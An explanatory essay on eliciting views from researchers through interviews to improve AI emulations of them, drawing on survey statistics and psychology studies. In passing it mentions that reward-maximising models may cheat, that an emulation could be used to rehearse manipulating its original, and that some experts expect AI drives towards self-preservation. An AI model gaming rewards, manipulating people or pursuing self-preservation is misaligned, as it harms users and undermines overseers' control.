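# Interviewing a researcher to fill gaps in their writings before emulating them with AI

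## What a researcher's writings leave out and what an interview is meant to add

An emulation of a researcher is a language model that answers questions and reasons as one particular person would. That person is the *original*, and the *corpus* is all the text from the original that the model uses, usually papers along with blog posts, talks and forum comments. No corpus covers everything the original thinks. When asked about a topic the original never wrote about, the model still tends to give a typical answer. One remedy is *elicitation*, which means asking people questions or setting them tasks to get them to state views or show reasoning they had not recorded. The transcripts then become part of the corpus.

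Much of the interest in emulating researchers comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising research directions than researchers to follow them. An emulation of a good researcher could run at any hour and in many copies.

Imitating a particular researcher looks unnecessary for some of this research. Wen and colleagues gave nine AI agents, not modelled on any particular person, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher and 1 means doing as well as a model trained on the correct answers, two of the human authors reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, though one of their best methods gave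 no clear gain when the team tried it at production scale. Anthropic ran a similar contest on ten alignment failures, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure. The best agents beat 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents with human ideas did not help them.

All of that work could be scored, but much alignment research can't be, which strengthens the case for imitating people. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating experimental work than conceptual work, because experiments give feedback and arguments about future AI systems mostly do not. The UK AI Security Institute adds that AI agents' mistakes are unlikely to resemble human ones, so reviewers may miss them. If nobody can check an answer directly, it matters a good deal whose judgement produced it. The essay *Training AI to do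 alignment research* therefore suggests, as a baseline, training agents to predict what the most reasonable people from many camps would do, then letting those agents research and debate at length. Trusting the agents is no worse than trusting the people they imitate, insofar as the imitation is faithful.

A commenter on the essay replied that anyone with a method for producing faithful simulations would already have more or less solved alignment. That is a fair objection to handing the whole field over to emulations, but it is weaker against modest uses, such as colleagues asking an emulation for a first opinion. In both cases, people would mostly ask the emulation questions that the researcher has not answered in print.

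### How a model uses a corpus

One of the two common ways to turn a corpus into an emulation is to place the texts, or passages retrieved from them, in the prompt ahead of the question, which leaves the model unchanged. *DeepConnect* (2026), a system for finding research partners in other disciplines, does this. It simulates a researcher by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a prompt that contains the person's name, their fields and the abstracts of all their publications. The reply R is drawn from the probability distribution P(R | Q, C), where Q is the user's question and C is the material about the researcher.

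The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on the corpus, shifting its parameters towards predicting what this person would write next. Fine-tuning may capture habits of phrasing and argument that a prompt conveys less well. But the developer has to repeat it whenever a better base model comes out, whereas anyone can add a new transcript to a prompt in minutes.

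Neither method adds information that the corpus lacks. Suppose a researcher named Adeney has published fifty papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) and nothing on international politics. Someone asks her emulation whether governments should sign a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI models. It replies that a cap could give safety research more time, but that verification would be hard and any state outside the treaty would gain an advantage. This is roughly what people in the field usually say, written in Adeney's style. But the real Adeney opposes such caps. Years of looking inside models have persuaded her that training compute is a poor predictor of dangerous abilities, and she would prefer a treaty that gives inspectors access to the models themselves. A reader who does not know her could not tell that the emulation's answer is not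 hers.

In the notation above, nothing in C bears directly on Q. The model can infer from the fifty papers what sort of person is speaking, so P(R | Q, C) settles near the answers that sort of person gives. This is *reversion to the average*, an emulation's drift towards the typical answer of a population or field when it lacks material about the person. *DeepConnect* addresses this by instructing the model to acknowledge when a topic is outside the researcher's documented expertise. That is honest and suits its purpose of letting users rehearse a first conversation with a possible partner, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know Adeney's view of treaties.

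### What published text omits

Topics Adeney never wrote about are the easiest gaps to find, because one can search fifty papers for a word like "treaty". Gaps within the topics Adeney did write about are harder to find.

Rejected ideas are one thing a researcher's writings leave out. In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) logged the keystrokes of computer science graduate students over four months, as five papers went from first draft to preprint. Across the five projects, the students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. Many of those deletions must be typing errors and rephrasings, but they also include any arguments the students tried and abandoned. A model given only the finished papers has no access to those arguments.

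Papers also leave out how confident a researcher is in each claim. Researchers write "may" and "suggests" both about claims they are very confident in and about claims they think are barely more likely than not. It is hard to tell from Adeney's papers alone which of her results she would defend against a hostile colleague and which she half expects to fail replication.

Papers also record only some of the steps between problem and result. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) is more hopeful, and treats introductions in particular as an outward trace of how an author solves problems. An introduction does show which gap an author thought worth filling and why. But authors generally finish their introductions once they know how the work came out, so they write down the line of argument that survived. The process of writing is much less orderly.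 Le and colleagues found that in more than half of all writing sessions, the students switched between three or more distinct aims, such as drafting, restructuring and polishing.

### The proposal to record researchers at work

Around the turn of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, people on AI safety forums began to argue that alignment researchers should record how they work, so that future models could learn from it. They reasoned that a ten-page paper can take years of thought, and that a model trained only on the paper learns little about the thinking behind it. They also thought that a model that imitates people would be less likely to cheat than one trained to maximise a reward, and that recordings of alignment researchers in particular would speed up safety work without helping the rest of AI research as much.

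The most detailed version of the proposal considered several possible sources. Google Docs already keeps edit histories, so past documents could be included, and a model could be trained to predict an author's next change from a half-finished draft. Screen recordings and keystroke logs would capture everything else that happens on a computer. Meetings would be useful because they contain many questions and objections. Spoken commentary, in which researchers narrate what they are doing, would explain the rest. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating an hour of his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer, so the proposal recommended only occasional commentary.

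Its author also raised the main objections. A central store of recordings would attract hackers and leakers, and some alignment results could be dangerous if misused. An outsider with access to a convincing emulation could practice dozens of conversations on it to learn how best to manipulate the original person. People who appear in someone else's recorded meeting have not consented. If recording became an expectation, the field might look like a surveillance cult and put newcomers off. The replies mostly proposed procedural safeguards: making participation voluntary, telling everyone in a meeting what the recording is for, limiting access to a few people, and letting contributors store their own data and decide when to release it. The danger also depends on the use, since a public chatbot exposes far more than a system that a few trusted operators run offline.

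Nobody appears to have published recordings of this kind from alignment researchers since the proposal. The field does have an older collection of finished text, the Alignment Research Dataset. Jacques, who helped to build it, reports that someone on OpenAI's alignment team has used it. People involved in such data collection warned early on that recording would have to take researchers almost no effort, or very few would do it.

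Outside alignment, the keystroke logs of Le and colleagues come closest. The team labelled each logged action with the writer's apparent intention. Producing text made up 57% of the actions, and planning of every kind made up less than 10%. Keystrokes don't capture most thinking, and a log that shows a deleted paragraph seldom shows why the writer deleted it. In a later pilot that Le worked on, three researchers each recorded two sessions of one to two hours on an ongoing project and afterwards reflected on their goals and difficulties, which supplies some of the missing reasons.

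The privacy objections have since been tested at Meta. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) describes a programme that logged employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach models how people use computers. Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it, worried about passwords and immigration documents, among other things. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could reach the data, including private conversations, which is the accident the forum proposal had warned about. Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had paused the programme. Because these were ordinary employees in a compulsory scheme, their reaction is a poor guide to how researchers who volunteered would feel.

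### Asking instead of recording

Elicitation avoids some of these problems. The researcher decides what to say, no bystanders are recorded, and the process takes hours rather than the months needed for continuous recording. It also lets someone choose the subject, whereas with passive recording Adeney could log every keystroke for a year and never mention treaties.

In a structured interview, a person or an AI system works through a prepared list of topics and follows up on the answers. A *targeted interview* bases its questions on gaps in the corpus. The interviewer checks what Adeney has written, finds nothing on governance, and asks, "If a minister wanted to know tomorrow whether to back a cap on training compute, what would you say, and what would change your mind?" The second half matters as much as the first because her reasons may apply to other policies that nobody thought to ask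 about.

A questionnaire doesn't allow follow-up questions, but it can cover more topics and makes answers easier to compare. Adeney might answer a hundred items in an hour, including "How likely is it, in per cent, that inspectors could verify a cap on training compute within five years?" Her answer would give the degree of confidence that her papers leave out. If her colleagues fill in the same form, their answers also show where her views differ from the rest of the field.

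A *think-aloud* is a recording of someone saying what passes through their mind while they work on a task. Psychologists have long used the technique. Here the interviewer gives Adeney a task: "Here is a draft clause on inspecting data centres. Decide whether it would work, and say whatever comes to mind as you go." The interviewer hopes to catch her false starts and the order in which she checks things, which she might not think to mention if asked for her opinion.

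Any of these yields little text. Two hours of speech is perhaps 15,000 words, while fifty papers of ordinary length contain about 400,000. The difference hardly matters in a prompt, because the developer can put the relevant passages right before the question, but in fine-tuning the papers could easily outweigh the interview.

### Scoring an emulation

Researchers test an emulation with *held-out questions*, which the person being emulated has answered but whose answers are withheld from the model. They score the emulation on how often it gives the same answer as that person. Comparing its scores with and without the interview transcript shows what the interview added.

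The meaning of an emulation's score depends on the test questions. *MirrorMind* (2025) tests emulations of 200 scientists, each built from 30 to 60 publications, with sixteen questions per scientist. Half of these are about whether the scientist has worked on a given concept, which can be checked in the publications. No record contains Adeney's view of treaties, so someone has to get the answer from her before it can be held out for testing.

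A raw score also needs to be compared with other scores. Suppose that Adeney answers 100 multiple-choice questions and her emulation matches her on 70. The *majority baseline*, the score from giving everyone the most common answer to each question, is 60. *Retest consistency* is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again later, and Adeney repeats 80 of hers after two weeks. Researchers often divide the emulation's score by retest consistency and report that it reaches 70/80, or 87.5%, of her own consistency. That sounds close to perfect, but the majority answers, which contain no information about Adeney, already reach 60/80, or 75%. The emulation has gained only 10 of the 20 points between the baseline and her own consistency.

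Retest consistency is a practical benchmark, but a model can exceed it. If Adeney would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a model that always says yes matches her with probability 0.9.

Replies to open technical questions can't be scored by counting matching answer options, so someone has to judge them. The original could grade them, or judges could try to tell the original's answers from the emulation's, an approach Brunet (2026) formalises in *Identity from the Outside*. The judges' advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for judges who are right 75% of the time. Brunet also insists on separating fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness. Judges who have never met Adeney may accept any fluent interpretability researcher as her, so the test is harder to pass when her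 co-authors are the judges.

Most of the published evidence concerns other kinds of people and questions. The best-known study, for instance, interviewed 1,052 members of the American public and scored their emulations largely on surveys. Such emulations fall back on the general public's average answer, and they are usually compared with a *demographic simulation*, a model told only a person's age, sex, politics and similar facts. A researcher's emulation would fall back on the consensus of a field. The equivalent comparison is with a model told only that it is an interpretability researcher with fifty papers. That model will be right about Adeney on many technical questions, because she agrees with her colleagues on them. Her emulation is worth having for the questions on which she disagrees with them. Those questions are hard to identify in advance because nobody has surveyed the field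 on most technical questions, so a proper baseline for Adeney would require surveying her colleagues first.

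## How much one answer can tell a model: the statistical argument for asking about the topic itself

Surveys of that kind already exist for members of the public. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used them to separate what a language model gets right about a particular person from what it gets right about people in general. They also measured how much a single earlier answer from the person helps the model, which is directly relevant to what an interviewer should ask.

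### Splitting an answer into four parts

Suppose that many researchers rate their support for a cap on training compute from 0 to 100, and that the average rating is 60. This average is the *item mean* ("item" is the survey researcher's word for a question). Adeney answers 20, so her deviation from the item mean is −40. Part of that may be habit. If she rates everything about 5 points lower than her colleagues do, −5 of the deviation is her *person signal*. Part of it may be chance, since she might have read an irritating article about treaties that morning. If her answers would average 26 over many askings, then −6 of the deviation is *noise*. The remaining −29 is her *person-by-item signal*, the stable part of her departure from the average that is specific to this question. Altogether:

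answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

20 = 60 − 5 − 29 − 6

From one answer, nobody can tell how much of the −40 is noise. Asking the same people the same question twice solves this. Write a person's deviation on the first occasion as s + e₁ and on the second as s + e₂, where s is the stable signal and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If the noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the other, only s can make the two deviations rise and fall together across people. The correlation between them is then

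Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e)),

which is the stable share of the variance. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of survey answers from about 2,000 Americans, contains such repeats, collected about four weeks apart. Across 49 of its questions, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612. Stable signal therefore accounts for 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise for 38.8%. They then used each person's average deviation over all the questions to divide the 61.2 points, and found that 6.4 were person signal and 54.8 were person-by-item signal.

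"Stable" here means stable over four weeks. A real change of mind within that time counts as noise, and repeating a remembered answer to be consistent adds to the signal.

### What the models recover

To score a model on the deviations alone, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. They then correlate the two sets of differences over all people and questions and square the result:

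de-meaned R² = Corr²(answer − item mean, prediction − item mean)

A model earns no credit on this measure for guessing the average well. They applied it to models that other teams had built for four datasets: Twin-2K-500; a set of 19 further studies with people from the same pool; SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments; and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey. They also compared each model's ordinary accuracy with that of always predicting the other participants' average answer.

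| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| 19 further studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

Each dataset defines accuracy differently, so scores can be compared only within a row. In every row, the item mean is more accurate than the model. On Twin-2K-500, people reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.63. The model reached 89.0% of that figure and the item mean 92.6%. Ahn and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found six papers that scored simulated individuals against the real people's answers to several questions. None compared its simulations with the item mean.

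The models' predictions do capture something about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing. But richer descriptions of the person added only a little. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10% with no description, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the full record of the person's earlier survey answers, including personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. Other models given the full record, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, so using a stronger model did not make up for missing information.

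In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using a different method. They took 12 tasks from Twin-2K-500 that compare two groups of people and tested whether the simulated people predicted who in each group would answer unusually high or low. The median correlation was 0.028. One task tests framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words. The simulations reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 in humans), but their correlation with individuals' answers was 0.003.

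Ahn and colleagues compared how well the person-by-item signal could be recovered by the model and by the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model was not given. On Twin-2K-500, the earlier answer recovered 58% of the signal and the model about 10%. The model recovered about a third of the person signal, but that signal is much smaller.

Fine-tuning made this worse in both datasets that allowed a comparison. The person-by-item signal that the models recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in the 19 further studies, and from 5.67 to 0.52 points in Twin-2K-500. In the 19 studies, the typical spread of the model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread after tuning, but the added differences between people did not match the real ones. On SocSci210, one fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the experiments in its training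 data and 0.73% on new ones, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%.

These results suggest that training a model on human answers does not necessarily make it faithful to individuals. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning a model on one researcher's papers, because all these models learned from short survey answers by many people.

### What one answer is worth

The earlier answer recovers only 58% of the signal because it contains noise of its own. If someone observes a signal s plus noise e, the best linear estimate of s explains Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e)) of the variance in s. With the Twin-2K-500 values, this is 54.8 / (54.8 + 38.8), or 58.5%, close to the 57.8% that Ahn and colleagues measured directly.

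The same formula covers cases beyond those in their study. The figures in the next table and the two paragraphs after it are illustrative calculations based on their variances, not results from their study. Averaging two answers to the same question halves the noise variance if the noise is independent. An answer to a different question helps only to the extent that the person's signal on that question correlates with their signal on the target question. If the correlation is r, the recovered share is r² times 58.5%.

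| What the model has from the person | Share of the target question's person-by-item signal |
|---|---|
| Two averaged answers to the exact question | 73.9% |
| One answer to the exact question | 58.5% |
| One answer to a related question, r = 0.7 | 28.7% |
| One answer to a related question, r = 0.5 | 14.6% |
| One answer to a related question, r = 0.3 | 5.3% |

The value of an answer falls quickly as the correlation weakens, because the correlation is squared. But one answer to a question with r = 0.5 still gives about 15%, more than the 10% the model got from a person's whole survey record. One answer matches the whole record at a correlation of about 0.42.

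An interviewer can of course ask many questions. Suppose there are k of them, and that the signals on all of these questions correlate r with the target and with one another. Together, the answers recover

k·r² / (1 + 0.708 + (k − 1)·r),

where 0.708 is the ratio of noise to signal, 38.8 / 54.8. Ten questions with r = 0.5 recover about 40%, and however many the interviewer adds, the total stays below 50%. That is still less than one answer to the exact question. With r = 0.2, which might describe questions about temperament or general outlook, it takes twenty answers to match a single one with r = 0.5.

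In Adeney's case, this is an argument for spending the hour on compute caps, inspections and verification rather than on her life story or how cautious she considers herself. General questions about herself may still help with topics nobody foresees. But if the interviewer already knows that governance is missing from her writings, asking about governance should be a much better use of the time.

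Ahn and colleagues note in their conclusion, however, that a stand-in for a person also has to answer questions the person was never asked. If an interviewer has already asked Adeney about compute caps, her colleagues can read her answer in the transcript. They need an emulation for related questions, such as ones about export controls on chips. The realistic gain is therefore somewhere in the lower rows of the table, and depends on how close the interviewer's questions are to the ones people later ask.

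An answer might tell a model more if it includes reasons. Adeney's reason for objecting to a cap also bears on export controls, licensing thresholds and reporting rules, but a rating of 20 out of 100 leaves that reason out. The survey data consist of ratings and choices, so they cannot show how much a reason adds.

### Where the argument is weaker

Some of the 54.8 points of person-by-item signal should be predictable from a good general description of the person. Person signal covers only a tendency to answer high or low on everything. Someone's politics is a general fact about them, but it will raise their answers to some questions and lower their answers to others, so most of its effect ends up in the person-by-item signal.

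The model recovered much more signal on some questions than on others. Twin-2K-500 includes ten questions about participants' own support for various policies. On these, the model recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance, roughly a quarter of the signal present. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, most of them from psychology experiments, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers contained nearly as much stable signal. In the ANES, the questions on party and ideology, each taken alone, had R² values of 18.75% and 21.42%, while the question on patriotism had 0.05%.

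A researcher's views on AI governance are more like policy opinions than responses to a framing experiment, so a model may well learn more about Adeney from a corpus than the overall figure of a tenth suggests. An earlier answer still did about three times as well as the model on the policy questions, at 38.8 points, compared with nearly six times as well over all 49 questions. People's policy views were also less noisy than their other answers, which makes each direct answer more informative.

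Ahn and colleagues say their comparison cannot distinguish two explanations for the low recovery. The descriptions may lack the relevant facts, or the model may fail to use facts that are there. An interview fixes only the first problem. Their reference test suggests that both occur. They fitted a ridge regression, a standard linear method, to the same records, using other participants' answers to each target question as training data. It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.35% on Twin-2K-500, against the model's 5.28%, and 9.00% against 4.44% on the 19 further studies. The records evidently held more than the model extracted. But 15.35% is a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable, so much of the signal may not have been in the records.

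*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) offers more evidence that models underuse the information they are given. The paper tested predictions of whether Twin-2K-500 participants would buy a product at a given price. An automated procedure, trained on 20 people and 20 products, selected seven survey questions about restraint in spending and taste for unusual brands, and wrote a rule for when each should matter. On 30 new people and 20 new products, replacing the full survey record with these seven answers and the rule raised accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623, and from 0.558 to 0.626 when scored against a second round of answers, even though it added no new facts about anyone. Part of the gain could come from better guesses about which products are popular, since those also raise accuracy. The result was still far below 0.850, the rate at which people's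 answers matched their own when they were asked again.

Both the regression and the purchasing rule had to learn from other people's answers to the same or very similar questions. Adeney's field has few surveys that collect such answers, so a model that emulates her has to infer which of her recorded views bear on a treaty. This is a reason to prefer interview questions whose relevance is obvious.

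### Whether related answers help in practice

The r = 0.5 row of the table assumes that a model makes the best possible use of a related answer. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this assumption with older models in *Beyond Demographics*. They had 564 Americans' opinions on 64 contested statements, grouped into nine clusters such as the supernatural, religion and partisan politics. They told a model a person's demographics and one of their beliefs, then asked it to predict the others. On a six-point scale, ChatGPT's average error was 1.70 with demographics alone, 1.67 with an added belief from a different cluster, and 1.34 with an added belief from the same cluster. When the prompt contained the answer they were asking for, the error was 0.42.

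The pattern fits the statistical argument well, but the seed belief was always the one most typical of its cluster, which is a favourable choice. The gains were also uneven. The error halved for statements about ghosts and similar matters, from 2.58 to 1.26, but barely changed for partisan politics, from 1.41 to 1.34. The figures can't be converted into shares of person-by-item signal, because average error also falls when a seed corrects the model's estimate of people in general.

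A larger and more recent test is less encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a long-running Dutch household panel to predict people's answers in 2023 from what they had said before. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with background facts and 52.1% with a written summary of earlier answers. Adding the earlier answers most similar to the target questions raised this only to about 53%. One likely reason is that the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the targets from the panel's recurring questionnaires, so there may often have been no closely related answer to add. Jia and colleagues observe that topics such as leisure and personality are hard to infer unless the person's history contains directly related evidence. Searching a corpus for the most similar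 passage helps little when even that passage is only loosely related to the question, whereas an interviewer can ask about the topic directly.

A researcher's opinions may also be more consistent with one another than a layperson's, since researchers argue about these questions for a living and notice when two of their views conflict. That would raise r and make every related question more informative. The best available evidence is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts that found two broad camps. People who expect future AI systems to be mere tools also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. The other camp expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wants technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

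These links are real but not necessarily strong. Field counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, and noise in both answers lowers the measured correlation. If the experts' answers were as noisy as those in Twin-2K-500, a correlation of 0.25 between answers would mean one of about 0.41 between the underlying signals. One answer would recover about 10% of the signal on the other question, roughly what the model recovered from a full survey record. Some pairs of beliefs will be more strongly correlated. Specific technical views that rest on a shared premise might be much more so, but nobody appears to have measured those.

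Field also asked experts whether they agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Their answers had little to do with their other views in the survey. Adeney's views on risk would therefore be a poor guide to her view on AI welfare, so an interviewer who wants to know it will have to ask her.

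## What people can report when asked: findings from psychology and from interviewing experts

Adeney may have no view on AI welfare and form one only when the interviewer asks. That view is still useful if she would form the same one next month, because her colleagues want to know what she would say if they asked her. But if her answer depends on her mood or the wording of the question, it is noise, and an emulation with it in its corpus will repeat it as her opinion.

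### Opinions that form when someone asks

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that many people answer survey questions about subjects on which they have no opinion. Political scientists now call such answers *nonattitudes*. His evidence came from a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or guessed, 6 people in 20 with fixed opinions would be enough to produce that result, since half of the other 14 would match their earlier answer by luck.

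Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If their opinions had drifted over those four years, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. A mix of people with fixed opinions and people answering at random would produce the pattern Converse found. He tested that model on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. Those who didn't switch either had fixed opinions or happened to give the same random answer twice, and the correlation for them should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those who didn't.

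Converse had picked the question about power and housing as the most likely to fit his model. The other questions fit less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. He roughly estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing.

Critics blamed the questions instead. Someone with a settled opinion may answer a vague question differently each time because they interpret it differently. Later statistical work that allowed for such error found that the underlying opinions were steadier. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020), for instance, examined nine sets of repeated interviews and found that views on immigration were remarkably stable through economic and political shocks. Most people have feelings about immigration, though, and Converse too had found steadier answers on race and jobs than on foreign aid. In reply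 to the complaint about wording, he searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had raised a subject of their own accord. Their answers to the fixed questions on that subject were much more stable than other people's, so the same wording worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. In 53 surveys, they asked people a two-option question, then several others, and then the first one again. On average, 23% changed their answer within minutes. Rewriting four older survey questions to current standards did not significantly affect how often people changed their answers. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate, and asked them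 to vote in races for four separate offices. The best strategy is to vote for A every time, but 45% of people did not.

People who picked their preferred option 87% of the time would change their answer at about that 23% rate, so even people with a fairly firm leaning could change their answers that often. A changed answer therefore doesn't always mean that someone has no opinion, but this doesn't rule out nonattitudes. Most of the 53 surveys asked people to choose between imaginary politicians described by lists of attributes, and nobody has a prior opinion about an imaginary politician. Converse had also considered whether the people in his random group were simply torn. He pointed out that, on power and housing, this would require some people to be completely certain and each of the others to be balanced at exactly 50–50, with nobody in between.

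Jenke and King's findings on haste and difficulty are easier to apply. People who spent two seconds on a choice between candidates were no more consistent than if they had tossed a coin. Instability fell as they took longer, and levelled off at about 22% at ten seconds. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than people with nothing on their minds. On a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale, 53% gave a different answer the second time, although seven options also allow more small changes than two. An hour for a hundred items gives Adeney 36 seconds each, which is plenty for a choice between two candidates but possibly not for a judgement about verifying a treaty.

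None of these studies followed researchers. Converse thought that 18 in 20 congressmen would keep to the same side after two years, but he had no repeated interviews with them and inferred this from how closely their survey answers matched their votes. He also described *issue publics*, the sets of people with real opinions on a given controversy, and found that people who belonged to one often did not belong to another. Adeney belongs to the issue public for interpretability but may be a layperson on treaties. A targeted interview therefore focuses on the subjects on which she is most likely to have no settled view. She may also have strong views on them that she never had occasion to publish, and an interviewer can't tell from her corpus which is the case.

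An interview may create the views it records. Converse recounts an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered logically connected propositions through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, but when the students answered again a week later, their answers contradicted one another less. Having to answer was apparently enough to make them reconcile their beliefs. An hour of questions about governance could do the same to Adeney, and her emulation would then reflect her views after the interview, which would differ slightly from those she held before it.

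### Defending answers one never gave

Experiments on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, suggest that an interviewer cannot easily tell whether an opinion is real by the quality of the arguments for it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original experiment, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, they presented the chosen photograph again and asked for the reasons. In a few of these cases they had secretly swapped the photographs, and people explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact turned down.

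Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions because faces matter little to most people. Participants filled in a paper survey on general principles and on issues then in the news. The experimenters had rigged the form to reverse the meaning of two statements later while leaving the participant's ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. The experimenters then asked participants to explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

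These people may still have had moral opinions. They had their own handwriting in front of them and little reason to suspect a trick, and some may have skimmed the statement and trusted their mark. But people can evidently defend a position fluently without having believed it beforehand. Researchers defend positions for a living, so an interviewer could infer even less from Adeney's fluency.

Asking the researcher whether she has always held a view won't settle the matter, because people can mistake a new opinion for an old one. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinion. Students who felt they had chosen freely to do so shifted towards the position they had argued. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinion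 as the old one. A control group remembered its earlier opinions without difficulty.

Human and AI interviewers often check their understanding by asking something like "So you would support a cap if inspections came with it?" If Adeney just agrees, the transcript credits her with a view that may be the interviewer's. It is safer to have her restate the position in her own words and to treat a simple yes as weak evidence.

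### Knowing what one thinks and knowing why

Suppose that Adeney does have a stable view on compute caps. The statistical argument for interviewing her rested partly on the possibility that her reasons might also apply to questions nobody asked. That depends on whether the reasons she gives are the ones that actually move her.

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have much access to the causes of their own judgments. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers asked about it directly.

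The same paper reports a more informative experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied which of five facts each reader got. Four were in the file: the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was that the reader would meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Comparing the average ratings of readers who did and did not get a fact shows its actual effect. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, only estimated how facts of this kind would affect their judgement of someone.

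| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so were observers who had read nothing. Both groups were wrong about the other three judgements in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons mostly consult their culture's theories about what influences such judgements. They proposed counting a report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

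That standard is almost exactly what an emulation needs. If any colleague would have attributed Adeney's stated reason for opposing caps to her, the model could have supplied it without an interview. If it is also not her real reason, including it does harm, because it makes the model more likely to answer related questions as a typical researcher would. Nisbett and Wilson add that reported reasons should become more stereotyped over time, since people forget the particulars and fill the gaps with theory.

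Their evidence has limits, some of which they point out themselves. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In the job-applicant experiment, each correlation rests on five pairs of averages, and because each woman read only one version of the file, nobody could check whether a particular woman was right about herself. Critics who reanalysed the data a year later found clear signs that the women knew something about their own judgements. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper can be unaware that an item's position on the right influenced her and still know what she was comparing while she decided.

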